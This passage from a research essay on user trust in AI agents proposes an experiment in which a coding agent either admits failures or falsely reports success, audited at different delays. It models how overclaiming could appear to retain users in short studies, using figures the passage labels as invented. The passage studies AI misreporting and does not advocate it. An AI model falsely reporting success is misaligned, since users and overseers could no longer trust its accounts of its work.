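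The survey is more useful as a warning about self-reports. Participants' accuracy on four mathematical problems fell from 95.2% on the easiest to 47.8% on the hardest. On the hardest, the share who believed their answer was correct was 34.6 percentage points higher than the share who were right, though fewer thought they could prove it. People who don't know they are wrong can't reliably report how often AI has misled them. A survey can record that a user feels satisfied with her agent after six months, but researchers would need the agent's logs to tell whether its reports were true, and a record of her actions to tell whether she checked them.

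### Goodwill built up over time

De Visser, Peeters and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams*, propose that people and robots build up "relationship equity", an emotional resource that predicts how much goodwill exists between two parties, and so how well their relationship will hold up. In their account, good experiences add to this goodwill, breaches reduce it, and the robot should use trust repair and dampening to keep the person's trust calibrated.

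The theory fits the finding that betrayal does more harm in the first round than after ten good ones. It also implies that the same admission could have different effects in two experiments if one tested new users and the other tested people with a year of good experience. Most laboratory participants are new users, so laboratory results may overstate how much trust an established agent loses by admitting failure.

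However, an overclaiming agent also builds up goodwill, as long as nobody finds out. If a user discovers the deception after six months, she might excuse it because of that goodwill. Or she might decide that the agent never deserved the goodwill, in which case a long history would make the discovery worse. The prisoner's dilemma experiment can't show which is more likely, because the partner's early cooperation was real and students learned of each betrayal immediately.

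### The missing experiment

None of these studies follows users for weeks while varying both whether an agent admits its failures and when users find out about them. Such an experiment could give all users the same coding agent, with the same successes and the same scheduled failures. The agent would admit each failure to half the users and report success to the other half. An independent audit would then confirm the admissions and correct the false reports, either immediately, two weeks later or at the end of the study.

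| Agent's report | Audit at once | Audit after two weeks | No audit during the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admits the failure | Confirmed admission | Admission confirmed later | Unconfirmed admission |
| Claims success | Overclaim discovered at once | Overclaim discovered later | Overclaim stays hidden unless the user checks |

Researchers would measure satisfaction after every task, count how often users open the log, and record whether they give the agent the next task or do it themselves. A weekly trust questionnaire would allow comparison with older studies, but it shouldn't be the main measure because the answers seldom change. Checking should take users some time, as it does in ordinary work, and their pay should depend on whether the work is really done. Researchers would have to hold any bonus until the end so that it doesn't reveal the overclaims, and then explain the deception.

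Some users will check the log and discover overclaims on their own. Researchers should still compare the groups as originally assigned, because users who choose to check probably differ from those who don't. Researchers should also treat quitting as an outcome and keep those who quit in the analysis.

The length of a study could determine whether admitting failure or overclaiming success appears to lose more users. Suppose two agents each fail once a week. One admits every failure, and each admission makes 2% of its remaining users quit. The other claims success every time and loses nobody until users discover the overclaims. Users discover 30% of them, always four weeks later, and 20% of the users who discover one quit. From the fifth week, the overclaiming agent therefore loses 6% of its remaining users each week.

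| Users remaining after | Admits failures | Overclaims |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 92% | 100% |
| 6 weeks | 89% | 88% |
| 12 weeks | 78% | 61% |

Researchers would report that overclaiming keeps more users if they stopped after four weeks, but fewer if they continued for twelve. These figures are invented. If users discovered only 5% of overclaims, the overclaiming agent would still have kept more users after a year. A real study would need to last well beyond the time users usually take to discover an overclaim.

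It would also need about 290 people in each of its six groups, or roughly 1,740 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between groups in which 70% and 80% of users continue. That may be one reason researchers so often run one-hour laboratory studies instead.

The three views make different predictions about trust and continued use.

| View | Audit at once | Audit after two weeks | No audit |
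|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting failure protects trust | Admissions do better from the first failure | Overclaiming does better until the audit, then falls below and stays there | No prediction that admissions do better |
| Admitting failure costs trust | Little or no advantage for admissions | Overclaiming does better until the audit, and the later loss doesn't cancel the gain | Overclaiming does better throughout |
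| Performance matters more than words | About equal, because both groups know of the same failures | Equal soon after the audit | Overclaiming does better, because users think it performs better |

All three views are compatible with users being more satisfied right after a hidden overclaim than after an admission, so that comparison can't decide between them. The delayed audit is the most informative condition, because afterward the groups differ only in what the agent had told them. If misled users then open the log more often for weeks, even for tasks that went well, they have stopped believing the agent's reports. If they check no more than users whose agent admitted everything, the false reports did little lasting damage.
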